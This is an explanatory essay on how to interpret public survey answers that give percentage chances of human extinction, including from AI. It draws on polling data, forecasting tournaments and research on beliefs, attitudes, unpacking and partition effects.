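# Do lay probability answers about human extinction express beliefs or attitudes?

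## What a percentage answer about extinction might mean

Some opinion researchers now ask members of the public how likely it is, as a percentage, that humanity will die out, whether from AI, nuclear war, disease or something else. The number a respondent gives is a *stated probability*. A person can give one without having estimated anything, and most people have had little reason to estimate the chance of extinction before being asked about it in a survey. Newspapers and campaigners still tend to quote these numbers as forecasts.

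An early survey shows the difficulty. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, asked 2,407 US adults for the percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so Rethink Priorities used a statistical model to adjust the results to the US adult population by age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. The estimated mean was 26% and the median 15%. The most common answer was near 1%, and about 13% of adults would have answered exactly zero. The subject was only beginning to reach public debate then, but it has since become familiar. In September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac University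 Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

The 2023 percentages seem inconsistent with other answers that Rethink Priorities collected. In the June survey, half of adults put the chance of extinction at 15% or more, but 68% worried at most "only a little bit" in daily life about the negative effects of AI. In April, Rethink Priorities had asked about extinction with a scale of words, and 66% had chosen "not at all likely". If opinion did not change between the surveys, at least one adult in six would have called a chance of 15% or more "not at all likely". Opinion may have changed, since the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had just published a statement by prominent AI figures that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But worry about AI had barely changed since April. Rethink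 Priorities warned that respondents might not grasp what their percentages implied, and that wording and answer options could affect their answers considerably.

### Five readings of one number

Suppose one of the 2,407 respondents answered 15%. She may have settled on roughly that figure before she opened the questionnaire, perhaps because she follows the subject. Her answer would then report a stored belief. A *belief* here is a person's estimate of how likely something is, which guides her inferences and choices and changes with evidence.

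She may also have worked the figure out on the spot. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that most people have conflicting views on most political issues and answer from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads, rather than from opinions as specific as the questions pollsters ask. This would explain why the same person gives different answers at different times and why trivial changes to a questionnaire shift the results. Asked about extinction, our respondent might think of a film, a headline, and the many predicted catastrophes that never came. She might also think of the Center for AI Safety's statement, which was in the Rethink Priorities questionnaire, if she read it before she typed her number. Her 15 would then be a *constructed answer*, one she worked out from what came to mind because she had no existing estimate. She may well think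 it true when she gives it, but she did not think it the day before and may have forgotten it by the evening. What comes to mind may also favor her own political side without her intending to mislead.

A respondent may instead have no estimate, only a strong feeling. An *attitude* is a favorable or unfavorable evaluation of something, such as AI or the companies that build it. If she finds AI development sinister and the questionnaire asks for a percentage, she may use the number to express that feeling, much as a patient rates pain from 0 to 10. She is answering sincerely, but someone who reads her answer of 15% as 15 chances in 100 will misinterpret it.

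The best evidence that people can answer this way comes from questions about money. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, looked at surveys that ask how much people would pay for a public good, such as the protection of a species, and at experiments in which mock jurors set punitive damages. In one study 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum judged items from a list of 37 public issues. Each visitor used a single scale: dollars, political support, importance, or the satisfaction of contributing. The dollar amounts ranked the issues almost as the other scales did, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.84, not far below the reliability of the individual scales (between 0.85 and 0.90). Kahneman and colleagues concluded that all four kinds of answer mostly express one shared feeling about each issue. They wrote the answer as a sum:

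$$X = A + S + e$$

Here *X* is the answer, *A* is the feeling that all the scales share, *S* is a part specific to the question, and *e* is error. In their data, *A* accounted for most of the variation in the answers.

This may not fully apply to extinction. The correlations are between group averages across many issues, so they don't show why one person answers 15 and another 60. Evidence can also bear on whether AI will kill everyone, whereas a dollar value for a falcon has no correct answer. Still, the dollar studies give a reason for caution when comparing people's answers. Nobody had told the respondents what a large amount was, so each had to choose their own scale, and the raw dollar figures were very noisy. Differences between the legal cases explained only 6% of the variation in the jurors' awards, compared with 49% for ratings of how severely to punish the defendant. When Kahneman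 and colleagues replaced each juror's awards with their rank order, the 6% rose to 51%. The jurors largely agreed about which cases were worse but hardly at all about what dollar amount matched a given severity. Percentages stop at 100, which leaves less room for people to use different scales, but two equally alarmed people could in principle still answer 15 and 60.

A respondent gives an *expressive response* to send a message, such as support for a party or alarm about a threat, rather than to report an estimate. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% may type 80 because she wants the industry regulated. Another respondent may type zero because he is tired of doomsayers, even though he thinks the chance is 10%. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, made this distinction for political rumors, where a Republican who tells a pollster that Barack Obama is a Muslim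 may believe it or may only be voicing opposition to Obama.

Political allegiance has become a more plausible motive for people's answers on this subject than it was in 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern that AI will end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. We would expect such a gap if people had begun to answer as members of a side, but also if liberals and conservatives had read different news and sincerely drawn different conclusions. The gap alone therefore cannot show that anyone is expressing allegiance rather than belief.

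Research on partisan answers also gives reasons not to assume bad faith. Graham and Yair (2023), who studied the claim that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election, noted that earlier experiments had found robust signs of expressive responding on some topics and none on others. In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman (2022) called the evidence for insincere answers on divisive matters limited and ambiguous. In their account, partisans often hold a stated belief loosely, as one of several interchangeable ways to justify an allegiance that hardly changes. Someone who held a 15 percent estimate this way would drop it with little regret if it became awkward and find another reason to distrust AI companies, but she would not be hiding a different, true estimate.

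Last, she may have had no settled opinion and typed 15 only because she had to enter something to reach the next page. Such an answer is a *nonattitude*, and it varies almost at random between interviews.

One answer can mix several of these. Kahneman and colleagues treat an answer as the sum of a feeling, a part specific to the question (*S*), and some error. A respondent's actual estimate of the odds would belong to *S*. Their mock jurors show that this part can respond sensibly to facts even where feeling dominates. The size of the defendant firm changed the damages that jurors set, since an award that ruins a small firm is trivial to a large one, but it changed neither their outrage nor their wish to punish. A stated probability could likewise mostly express dread and still change slightly when the respondent learns something relevant.

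Respondents may also differ in what they mean by a percentage. The mean of 26% is well above the median because a long tail of respondents gave high numbers. If a fifth of the sample answered 70% on average, for example, they alone would contribute 14 of the 26 points. If the many answers near 1% are real estimates and the high answers mostly express feeling or protest, the mean combines estimates with attitudes.

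### What makes a state a belief

The usual test of a belief is what a person would stake on it. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, treated a degree of belief as a disposition to act, which an observer can measure by the wagers the person is willing to accept. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the idea with a bet that pays £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If *x* is your degree of belief in rain, the expected payoff is

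$$x \cdot £1 + (1 - x) \cdot £0 = £x,$$

so the highest price you would willingly pay reveals *x*. Someone who would pay 15 pence and no more believes in rain to degree 0.15, provided that she values small sums in proportion to their size.

Ramsey's own version does without money. Find an outcome α such that the person does not care whether she gets α for certain, or instead gets β if *p* is true and γ if *p* is false. Her degree of belief in *p* is then

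$$\frac{\alpha - \gamma}{\beta - \gamma},$$

where the letters stand for how much she values each outcome. With £1 for β, nothing for γ and the price of the bet for α, this gives the rain example again.

Betting also shows why beliefs have to fit together. Suppose someone gives rain a 40% chance and no rain a 70% chance, and will buy bets that pay £1 at matching prices. She pays 40 pence to bet on rain and 70 pence to bet against it, £1.10 in all. Exactly one bet pays out, so she loses 10 pence whatever the weather does. Ramsey called such a set of bets a "book" against the person, and concluded that degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability to be consistent. This consistency is called *coherence*. People often break the rules, so a single slip does not prove that someone has no beliefs. But if a person's numbers bore no relation to one another, an observer would have little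 reason to call any of them an estimate.

A belief should also change with evidence, and by roughly the right amount. Suppose our respondent believes the probability is 15%, which is odds of 15 to 85. She then reads a report that she thinks would be twice as likely to appear if AI will cause extinction as if it will not. Her odds should double to 30 to 85, a probability of about 26%. If her answer stays at 15% after she reads the report, or if any alarming headline raises it to 60%, it looks less like an estimate.

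Beliefs about extinction are hard to infer from actions because people also care whether it happens. Ramsey built his scale starting from propositions he called ethically neutral, meaning that the person does not mind in itself whether they are true. Few propositions are less neutral than the end of humanity. A voter who backs strict rules for AI may think extinction fairly likely, or may think it very unlikely but so terrible that even one chance in a thousand justifies the rules. Her vote reflects both how likely she thinks extinction is and how bad she thinks it would be, and an observer who sees only the vote cannot separate the two.

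Kahneman and colleagues adopted the psychologists Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken's definition of an attitude as a tendency to evaluate a particular thing with some degree of favor or disfavor. An attitude has a direction, for or against, and an intensity, but the intensities of several attitudes don't have to add up to any particular total. An attitude also depends on how a person pictures the thing, so people can feel differently about the same packet of meat depending on whether the label reads 5% fat or 95% fat-free. People also evaluate a thing against others of its kind, so comparing it with something of a different kind can change their evaluation. Museum visitors who saw one problem at a time rated damage to coral reefs as more important than a rise in a bone-marrow cancer among the elderly. Visitors who saw the cancer second and were told to consider both problems rated it well above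 the reefs.

The finding most relevant to extinction is that quantity has little effect on people's answers. In a study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, respondents said how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Some read that 2,000 birds died each year, others 20,000, and others 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that each respondent pictured one exhausted bird soaked in oil and offered an amount that reflected how the picture made them feel. A question about "extinction by 2100" may work in the same way. If respondents picture an empty world, they would picture the same world if the date were 2050.

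People also neglect quantity when they sincerely estimate probabilities, which weakens this contrast. When told that a man is argumentative and flashy, they judge him more likely to be a lawyer than an engineer and give too little weight to how many lawyers and engineers there are. Kahneman and colleagues attribute both this error and the bird example to the habit of judging by a typical example. A respondent who ignores quantity may therefore be expressing a feeling or giving an honest estimate reached by a poor method.

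### What each reading predicts

Researchers can still partly tell the readings apart, because they predict different results when a survey changes its question or follows its respondents. The table gives each reading's predictions for six tests. Readings that share a letter in a row predict the same result, so that test cannot separate them.

| Test | Stored belief | Constructed answer | Attitude put into a number | Expressive response | Nonattitude |
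|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of format | Little change | Number shifts (A) | Number shifts (A) | Stays at the alarmed or the dismissive end | Number shifts (A) |
| Change of time horizon | Higher for a longer period | Higher only if the length of the period comes to mind | Little change on average (A) | Little change on average (A) | Little change on average (A) |
| Re-interview | Mostly stable (A) | Drifts with what comes to mind | Mostly stable (A) | Mostly stable (A) | Close to random |
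| Accuracy payment | Little change (A) | May move (B) | Little change (A) | May move (B) | Little change on average (A) |
| Policy support | Higher number, more support (A) | Higher number, more support (A) | Higher number, more support (A) | Higher number, more support (A) | No link |
| Private behavior | Changes in plans that depend on the odds | Little or no link (A) | Acts that express the feeling, such as avoiding AI products | Little or no link (A) | Little or no link (A) |

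Support for regulation is the test journalists use most readily, but it is the least able to distinguish beliefs from attitudes. People who think extinction is likely can be expected to want rules for AI, but so can people who merely detest AI and people who gave a high number because they already wanted rules. A strong correlation between stated probabilities and policy views therefore rules out little except that the answers are pure noise.

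The results of paying respondents for accuracy are easy to misread. If payment doesn't change their answers, deliberate exaggeration becomes less likely, but the answers may still express feelings, because a respondent who sincerely expressed a feeling as a number has no reason to change it. Graham and Yair make a related point about election fraud, that a test for expressive responding gives an incomplete picture of whether people believe what they say. If payment does change the answers, that doesn't prove the unpaid answers were insincere, because money may make respondents think harder about a question they had never considered. On Malka and Adelman's account, it may also lead them to give up a claim they held loosely.

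Varying the time horizon does more to separate estimates from feelings. Extinction by 2050 would also count as extinction by 2100, so nobody can coherently think the earlier date more likely, and most people who hold an estimate should give the later date a higher probability. The test works best when separate groups answer about each date. Kahneman and colleagues report that people who see a quantity vary from one question to the next start to take it into account, even in judgments that otherwise ignore it, so someone who answers about both dates in a row may raise the second number just because she notices the contrast. Similar answers for both dates can still reflect estimates, since a respondent who thinks the danger will come within twenty years or not at all should give nearly the same figure for 2050 and 2100.

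Private behavior seems to be the test closest to Ramsey's, since it shows what people do when no pollster is watching. But it is a weak test of whether the typical respondent believes the probability they stated. A 15% chance of extinction between 2023 and 2100, spread evenly over the period, comes to about 0.2% a year and about 6% over the first thirty years. Someone who fully believed that could reasonably keep paying into a pension. The test is stronger for respondents in the long upper tail, who would have to explain why they had changed none of their plans if they believed the chance was 70% or 80%.

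## Experiments that change the format of the question

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) estimated the chances of various catastrophes and argued about them online. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the arguments barely changed either group's estimates. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

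The Institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. Their median answers were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, recalled wondering at first whether his team had learned anything from the specialists that it could not have learned from random people online.

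His team then went back to the same sample with a different question. Respondents saw the odds of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in X to give humanity a "1-in-X" chance of going extinct by 2100. The median answer was 1 in 15 million, and for extinction from AI it was 1 in 30 million. These medians were lower than those from the earlier question by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, respectively.

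If anyone could collect, a ticket that pays £1 million on human extinction by 2100 would be worth £50,000 at the first median and less than 7 pence at the second. The examples contained no information about extinction that could justify such a change. If the typical respondent had formed an estimate before the survey, they should have given much the same answer to the new question.

The medians don't show how many people changed their answers, though. Nearly half the sample could have kept giving 5% or more while everyone else dropped to one in many millions, and the median would still have fallen sharply.

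### Two changes at once

The follow-up changed both the unit and the examples, so we can't tell how much of the drop each caused. The unit could matter a lot. As a percentage, 1 in 15 million is about 0.0000067%, which few people will type into a survey. In the "1 in X" format, they can give a smaller probability by adding a few zeros. That format also has no way to enter zero, so someone who would have typed 0% has to pick a large number instead.

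The examples may have taught people how small a probability can be, or they may have acted as an anchor, a number that pulls answers toward itself whether or not it is relevant. Respondents had also answered once already, so some may have taken the rare events in the second question as a hint that their first answers were too high.

A replication could separate these effects by assigning new respondents at random to four groups:

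| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Median of 5% in the first survey | Missing |
| "1 in X" | Missing | Median of 1 in 15 million in the follow-up |

The missing percentage group would see the chance of death by lightning written as 0.0003%. Both groups in the bottom row should give tiny probabilities if the unit is the cause, and both groups in the right-hand column should if the examples are. Two more groups could see only fairly common events, such as rolling a five with a die, to test whether people's answers follow whatever range the researchers display.

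Karger's team removed the rarest examples from the list and asked again, and several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thought they might be badly miscalibrated or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low, but he wasn't sure how to tell which.

### The options on offer

Median estimates of extinction risk can differ greatly even when the question stays the same. In 2017 the researcher Spencer Greenberg ran several surveys about human extinction in the next 50 years on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Two of them had identical wording and more than 200 respondents each. The median was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other, which is 100,000 times lower.

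The rest of the distribution was much steadier. Across Greenberg's surveys, the mean and the share of people who chose 50% or more both stayed between 11% and 18%. His respondents picked from 18 options, six of them below 1%. Probably about half of each sample picked one of those six and the rest picked 1% or more, so a few people's answers determined which side of 1% the median fell on. The drop in the tournament's survey may likewise overstate how far a typical person moved.

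Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and societal responses*, surveyed 2,073 people in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia in 2013, using a scale with no option below 1 in 100. That lowest option was labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled "Slight possibility". On this scale, 24% of respondents put the chance of extinction in the next 100 years at 50% or more. Someone who thought extinction was a slight possibility, but had no number in mind, would have been recorded as answering 20%.

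People rarely give very small probabilities on an open scale either. In a 2018 survey, 395 American crowd workers could type any percentage. Asked about extinction in the next 100 years, 20% typed 0 and 12% typed 1, but only 4% typed anything in between. The survey also randomly asked some people whether humans would "go extinct" and others whether they would "be wiped out", and found no significant difference in their answers. For these respondents at least, the verb mattered less than offering a list of small numbers apparently does.

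High answers seem less sensitive to the scale than low ones. In the 2018 survey, 13% of respondents put the chance of extinction in the next century at 50% or more, roughly half of Randle and Eckersley's 24%. That gap is small compared with the swings in the medians, and the scale may not explain it, since the surveys also differ in country, year and recruitment. People who think extinction is quite likely say so even when a third of the options are below 1%, as in Greenberg's survey.

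### Words and dates

Rethink Priorities' verbal-scale results from April 2023 are more consistent with its June percentages than they first appear, because the questions covered different periods. In April, 66% of US adults said that AI was "not at all likely" to cause extinction in the next ten years, and 9% thought it at least moderately likely. For the next 50 years, the figures were 46% and 22%. The June question covered the period to 2100, and half of adults gave a probability of 15% or more.

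If the risk is the same every year, a 15% chance by 2100 is equivalent to about 10% over 50 years and 2% over ten. Many people would call a 2% chance "not at all likely", so the answers to the two surveys could be consistent. The 46% who dismissed the risk over 50 years and the half who gave 15% or more by 2100 could be entirely different people.

This agreement is weak evidence of a stable estimate, however, because the verbal options are coarse. The lowest, "not at all likely", could mean either 2% or 1 in 15 million. Verbal answers also depend on how researchers set up the question. Shortly before the April survey, YouGov asked about extinction from AI with no time limit, and 44% called it somewhat or very likely.

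The tournament's public survey also asked when humans would go extinct, and Bridget Williams and the Institute report that the college graduates' median answer was the year 2500. If the graduates meant that extinction is as likely before that year as after it, then with a constant yearly risk their answer implies a chance of about 11% by 2100. That is twice the median they gave as a percentage and more than a million times the median they gave as odds. But they may not have meant that. Someone could picture a disaster, guess when it might happen and type the year without considering probabilities. Williams notes that the survey didn't collect people's reasons.

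Experts show format effects too, so these effects alone cannot prove that a person has no beliefs. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed AI researchers, who presumably had some views about the future of AI. Some questions asked for the probability that an event would happen by a given date, and others asked for the date by which it would reach a given probability. The two formats are logically equivalent apart from sampling different points, yet the researchers' answers differed on every prediction question. The survey team averaged the two sets of answers, which yields a single forecast but doesn't show which set was closer to what the researchers believed.

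More careful instructions may not help much at the low end of the probability scale. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, explained what 0%, 50% and 100% mean. Those explanations help a respondent decide which half of the scale her answer belongs in, but not whether to answer 1% or 0.00001%.

### A belief without a number

One explanation for these results is that many people do hold a belief about extinction, roughly "possible but very unlikely", but don't attach a number to it. They give a percentage that sounds low to them or, if asked for odds after reading about lightning, odds that sound low compared with that example. Karger suspects that people who state a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000.

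He told Rodriguez a story about Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. As he remembered it, an interviewer on a *New York Times* podcast asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and would lean toward a lower risk, before settling on about 15%. She seems to have meant the number as reassurance.

An exercise from the same interview shows how someone can know something about a probability without knowing the number. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given person in the US would die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed below 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that deadly stings were probably more common than deadly lightning strikes and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. Her new answer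 went well past the lightning figure, in the right direction, so she wasn't simply pulled toward it. She already had a sense of which risk was larger, and the lightning figure let her turn it into a number. This was one person and one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether examples improve forecasts on average.

The other explanation is that respondents have a feeling about extinction or AI and mark it on whatever scale they get. Someone who finds the subject silly would choose the lowest option on any list, and someone mildly uneasy would choose one slightly higher. The mock jurors in Kahneman and colleagues' study used dollar amounts this way.

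Both accounts predict that people's answers will change with the scale, so the experiments so far cannot distinguish between them. Each account also has trouble explaining some of the results. If the typical graduate in the tournament's survey thought extinction was about as unlikely as anything on the list, it is odd that she first gave 5% when she could have typed 1 or 0. If she was only expressing a feeling, it is odd that she rated extinction less likely than a newborn becoming president, since a mildly uneasy person could have placed it among the more likely events on the list.

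Researchers could ask people who had just given a percentage, and had seen no list, a question without numbers, such as "Which is more likely, that humanity dies out by 2100 or that a random newborn becomes US president?" If most of those who typed 5% chose the newborn, they would have a real ranking of likelihoods that their percentages misreport. If most chose extinction, the tiny odds in the follow-up would look like a product of the list.

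The low answers seem better explained as rough beliefs than as attitudes, because respondents who saw the odds of other events apparently used them as comparisons. Such beliefs would still be too vague to guide many choices. A person who accepts both 5% and 1 in 15 million cannot say whether the £1 million ticket is worth tens of thousands of pounds or a few pence. The high answers need a separate explanation, since a person who gives 60% is not struggling to express a tiny probability.

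### Whether the order of threats survives

If people know which threats are more likely but not how likely they are, their rankings should hold up better than their numbers. Several surveys have asked about nuclear war and AI in different formats:

| Format | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share rating the threat somewhat or very likely to end humanity (YouGov, 2023) | 70% | 44% |
| Share choosing it among up to three likely causes (YouGov, 2023) | 55% | 17% |
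| Share choosing it as the single most likely cause (Rethink Priorities, April 2023) | 42% | 4% |
| Median probability of extinction by 2100 (tournament's public survey, 2022) | 2% | 2% |

Nuclear war ranks above AI in the first three rows. Asteroids also ranked above AI when YouGov had people rate each threat and when Rethink Priorities had them pick one. The difference between nuclear war and AI disappears in the percentage answers, perhaps because so many low answers fall on the same few whole numbers. For extinction by 2030, however, the graduates' median was 1% for nuclear war and 0.001% for AI.

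Rankings also remove differences in how people use numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks too. Karger said that this could reflect a real belief that the world is fragile or just a pessimistic temperament. Either way, a person's ranking shows how she compares the threats, which her general level of alarm does not.

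A stable order may still not reflect judgments of likelihood. The museum visitors' rankings also held up across scales, and Kahneman and colleagues attributed that to feeling. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to pick climate change as the likeliest cause of extinction, while Republicans were more likely to pick nuclear war. Because the surveys in the table used different samples, they show that the order is stable for the public as a whole, but not whether it is stable for any one person.

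Open questions avoid suggesting AI to people. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a survey of 300 people who listed three possible causes of extinction in order of probability. The Observatory counted "robots" and "computers" as AI but not "technology". Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults a similar question. Such lists show which threats come to mind, which is useful for studying constructed answers, but a threat can come to mind easily because it is in the news.

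### Testing formats on rare events with known odds

Researchers can't check which format gives the more accurate probability of extinction, but they can test formats on other rare events. Avital Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute described plans to do this after the tournament. They noted that people often treat very small probabilities as zero until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. Their proposals included asking only whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a named event, such as a lightning strike. They also proposed having forecasters judge tiny probabilities in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the right answers.

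By September 2024, Pavel Atanasov, who works with the Institute, was leading a large experiment on low and moderate probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some formats were producing more accurate forecasts of rare events than others, though the team had data from only a few hundred people and the result might not hold up. The Institute had not yet tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts, so these groups' median answers of 1% and 6% might also depend on the percentage scale.

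Success with lightning may not carry over to extinction, because lightning deaths have a base rate (a known frequency in past data) and human extinction does not. Karger suggested working up to extinction through questions for which past data are steadily less useful, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now.

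## Tests of whether the numbers fit together

Changing the scale changes people's answers, but it doesn't reveal which answer, if any, they believe. Researchers can also keep the scale fixed and check whether the answers agree with one another. Nobody knows the true probability of extinction, but the rules of probability still limit which numbers one person can consistently hold. Three rules matter most here:

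- A longer period cannot carry less risk, so a 100-year probability must be at least as high as a 50-year one.
- Exclusive causes cannot sum to more than the total. If you give extinction by 2100 a 10% chance, your probabilities for AI, nuclear war and disease as the main cause cannot add up to 15%.
- An event and its complement (the event not happening) must sum to one. The bettor who gave rain 40% and no rain 70% broke this rule.

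Stated probabilities can be easier to check for consistency than large bets. *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method* (Wakker, 2002) describes a hypothetical person who values two tickets at $300,000 each. One pays $1 million if an event happens, and the other pays $1 million if it doesn't. Her prices suggest a probability of 30% for each outcome, which breaks the complement rule that the two must sum to 100%. But she may believe that each outcome has a 50% chance, which satisfies the rule, and simply prefer a safe sum to a gamble on a larger one.

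### Longer periods

In the 2018 survey of 395 American crowd workers, each person typed the percent chance that humans would die out within 50, 100 and 500 years. The medians were 1%, 5% and 20%, which obey the first rule. If the risk is the same every year, a probability *p* over *T* years implies an annual risk of

$$h = 1 - (1 - p)^{1/T}$$

The implied annual risk is about 0.020% from the 50-year answer, 0.051% from the 100-year answer and 0.045% from the 500-year answer. The last two are close, but the first is less than half as large. A risk of 1% per 50 years would compound to $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, over 500 years. The median 500-year answer was about twice that.

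The annual risk need not be constant. Taken together, the medians imply a risk of about 0.02% a year for the first 50 years, 0.08% a year for the next 50 and 0.04% a year after that. Someone could believe that the danger will peak around the end of this century. But people might also type round numbers like 1, 5 and 20 to mean "hardly any", "a bit more" and "quite a lot more".

Medians can also obey the rule when individuals do not. Here are three invented respondents:

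| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Respondent B | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Respondent C | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 20% |

Each hypothetical respondent at least once gives a lower probability for a longer period than for a shorter one, yet their medians match the survey's exactly. The survey's author did not report how many of the 395 real respondents did this.

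Group means can also make respondents look inconsistent when each of them has compounded the risk correctly. The mean answers were 8%, 16% and 29%. Respondents may seem to have nearly ignored the longer period, because a steady risk of 8% per 50 years would compound to 57% over 500 years. But if a tenth of a group gave an 80% chance for 50 years and everyone else gave zero, the group's mean would start at 8% and could never pass 10%, even if every member compounded the risk perfectly.

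A more serious problem is that every respondent answered all three questions and could adjust each number to fit the others. A cleaner test would use only each person's first answer, given before they had another question to compare it with. The survey put the questions in random order, so roughly 130 people should have answered each one first. If these first answers also rose with the length of the period, people were probably taking time into account without a prompt. If they were about the same for 50 and 500 years, the rise in the medians came mostly from the contrast between questions. The groups are large enough to show a difference like the one in the full results, where the share of people answering 50% or more rose from 6% for 50 years to 30% for 500. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

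The respondents were fairly sure of their answers. Their median confidence was 80 for the 50-year answer and 57 for the 500-year answer, on a scale from 0 ("I have no idea") to 100 ("I am totally sure"). Yet 49 of them volunteered in a comment box that they rarely or never think about human extinction. Respondents may have been confident only that extinction is very unlikely to happen soon.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One group of 1,321 estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A separate group of 655 answered the same question about the next 100 years only. The median was 5% in both groups, and the means were 16.2% without the time limit and 14.4% with it. These answers are consistent,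 since the risk within 100 years cannot exceed the risk over all time, but the small gap is hard to interpret. The respondents may have thought that the danger would come within a century or not at all, or they may have given little thought to the time limit.

### Naming the parts

Psychologists have found that people often break the rule about exclusive causes. In one experiment, participants estimated the probability that a death in the United States was from cancer (18%), a heart attack (22%) or some other natural cause (33%). These add up to 73%, but other participants put the probability of natural causes as a whole at only 58%. When people give the parts of an event a higher total probability than the whole, the pattern is called *subadditivity*.

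Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained it by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of *support*, roughly the strength of the evidence for it that a person can bring to mind. If *s* stands for support, the judged probability of description *A* against its alternative *B* is

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

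Listing specific possibilities in a description, which Tversky and Koehler called *unpacking*, tends to give it more support than a general description has, because the list reminds people of things they had overlooked and makes each one more vivid. The judged probability of *A* therefore rises when *A* is unpacked and falls when *B* is. The theory also predicts that people will obey the complement rule, since *P(A, B)* and *P(B, A)* have the same denominator and must sum to one.

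Doctors show the same pattern. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford and told them that she had only one condition. Half the doctors divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list. On the long list, "none of the above" and the three added diagnoses got 69% in total, and gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

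Redelmeier and colleagues then described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician judged the probability of one outcome: that he would die in hospital, die later within a year, live for one to ten years, or live longer than that. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which sum to 164%. Medical students were asked only about whether a patient like this would survive his hospital stay. Half judged the probability that he would survive, and the other half judged the probability that he would die. Their average answers were 78% and 21%, which sum to 99%.

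The wording also affected what people would do. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache and asked whether they would order a brain scan. Of the students whose list of possible diagnoses named only sinusitis, 20% said yes, compared with 32% of those whose list also named more serious conditions, such as bleeding around the brain. Unpacking can therefore change the judgment that guides a choice, not just the number someone reports.

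### Categories as a starting point

The way a question divides up the possibilities can also change the answer, even without reminding anyone of something they had forgotten. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that it will be or it won't, so someone who knows nothing about the weather might start from 1/2. Other people gave the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of 1/7. People's answers leaned toward the starting point their wording implied, an effect called *partition dependence*.

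In the first experiment, 94 people answered the Sunday question and two others like it. When the wording brought the whole set of days, teams or companies to mind, 49% of answers gave each member an equal share, compared with 19% with the other wording. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated the work with 603 Americans and found weaker effects. The median probability for Sunday was about 24% with the two-way wording and 15% with the seven-way wording. For a question about which of 30 stocks would rise most, the wording made no clear difference.

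Fox and Rottenstreich also found that wording affected a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if one particular stock rose most. In their experiment, 23% took the gamble with the two-way wording and 11% with the other wording. In Ding and Feldman's experiment, the figures were 21% and 24%. But the wording had barely changed their participants' stated probabilities for the stock question either, so there was little reason to expect it to affect the choice.

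In Fox and Clemen's *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), the explanation is that people start by giving every category an equal share and then don't adjust enough for what they know. A weighted average is a simple way to write this:

$$\text{answer} = w \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1 - w) \cdot b$$

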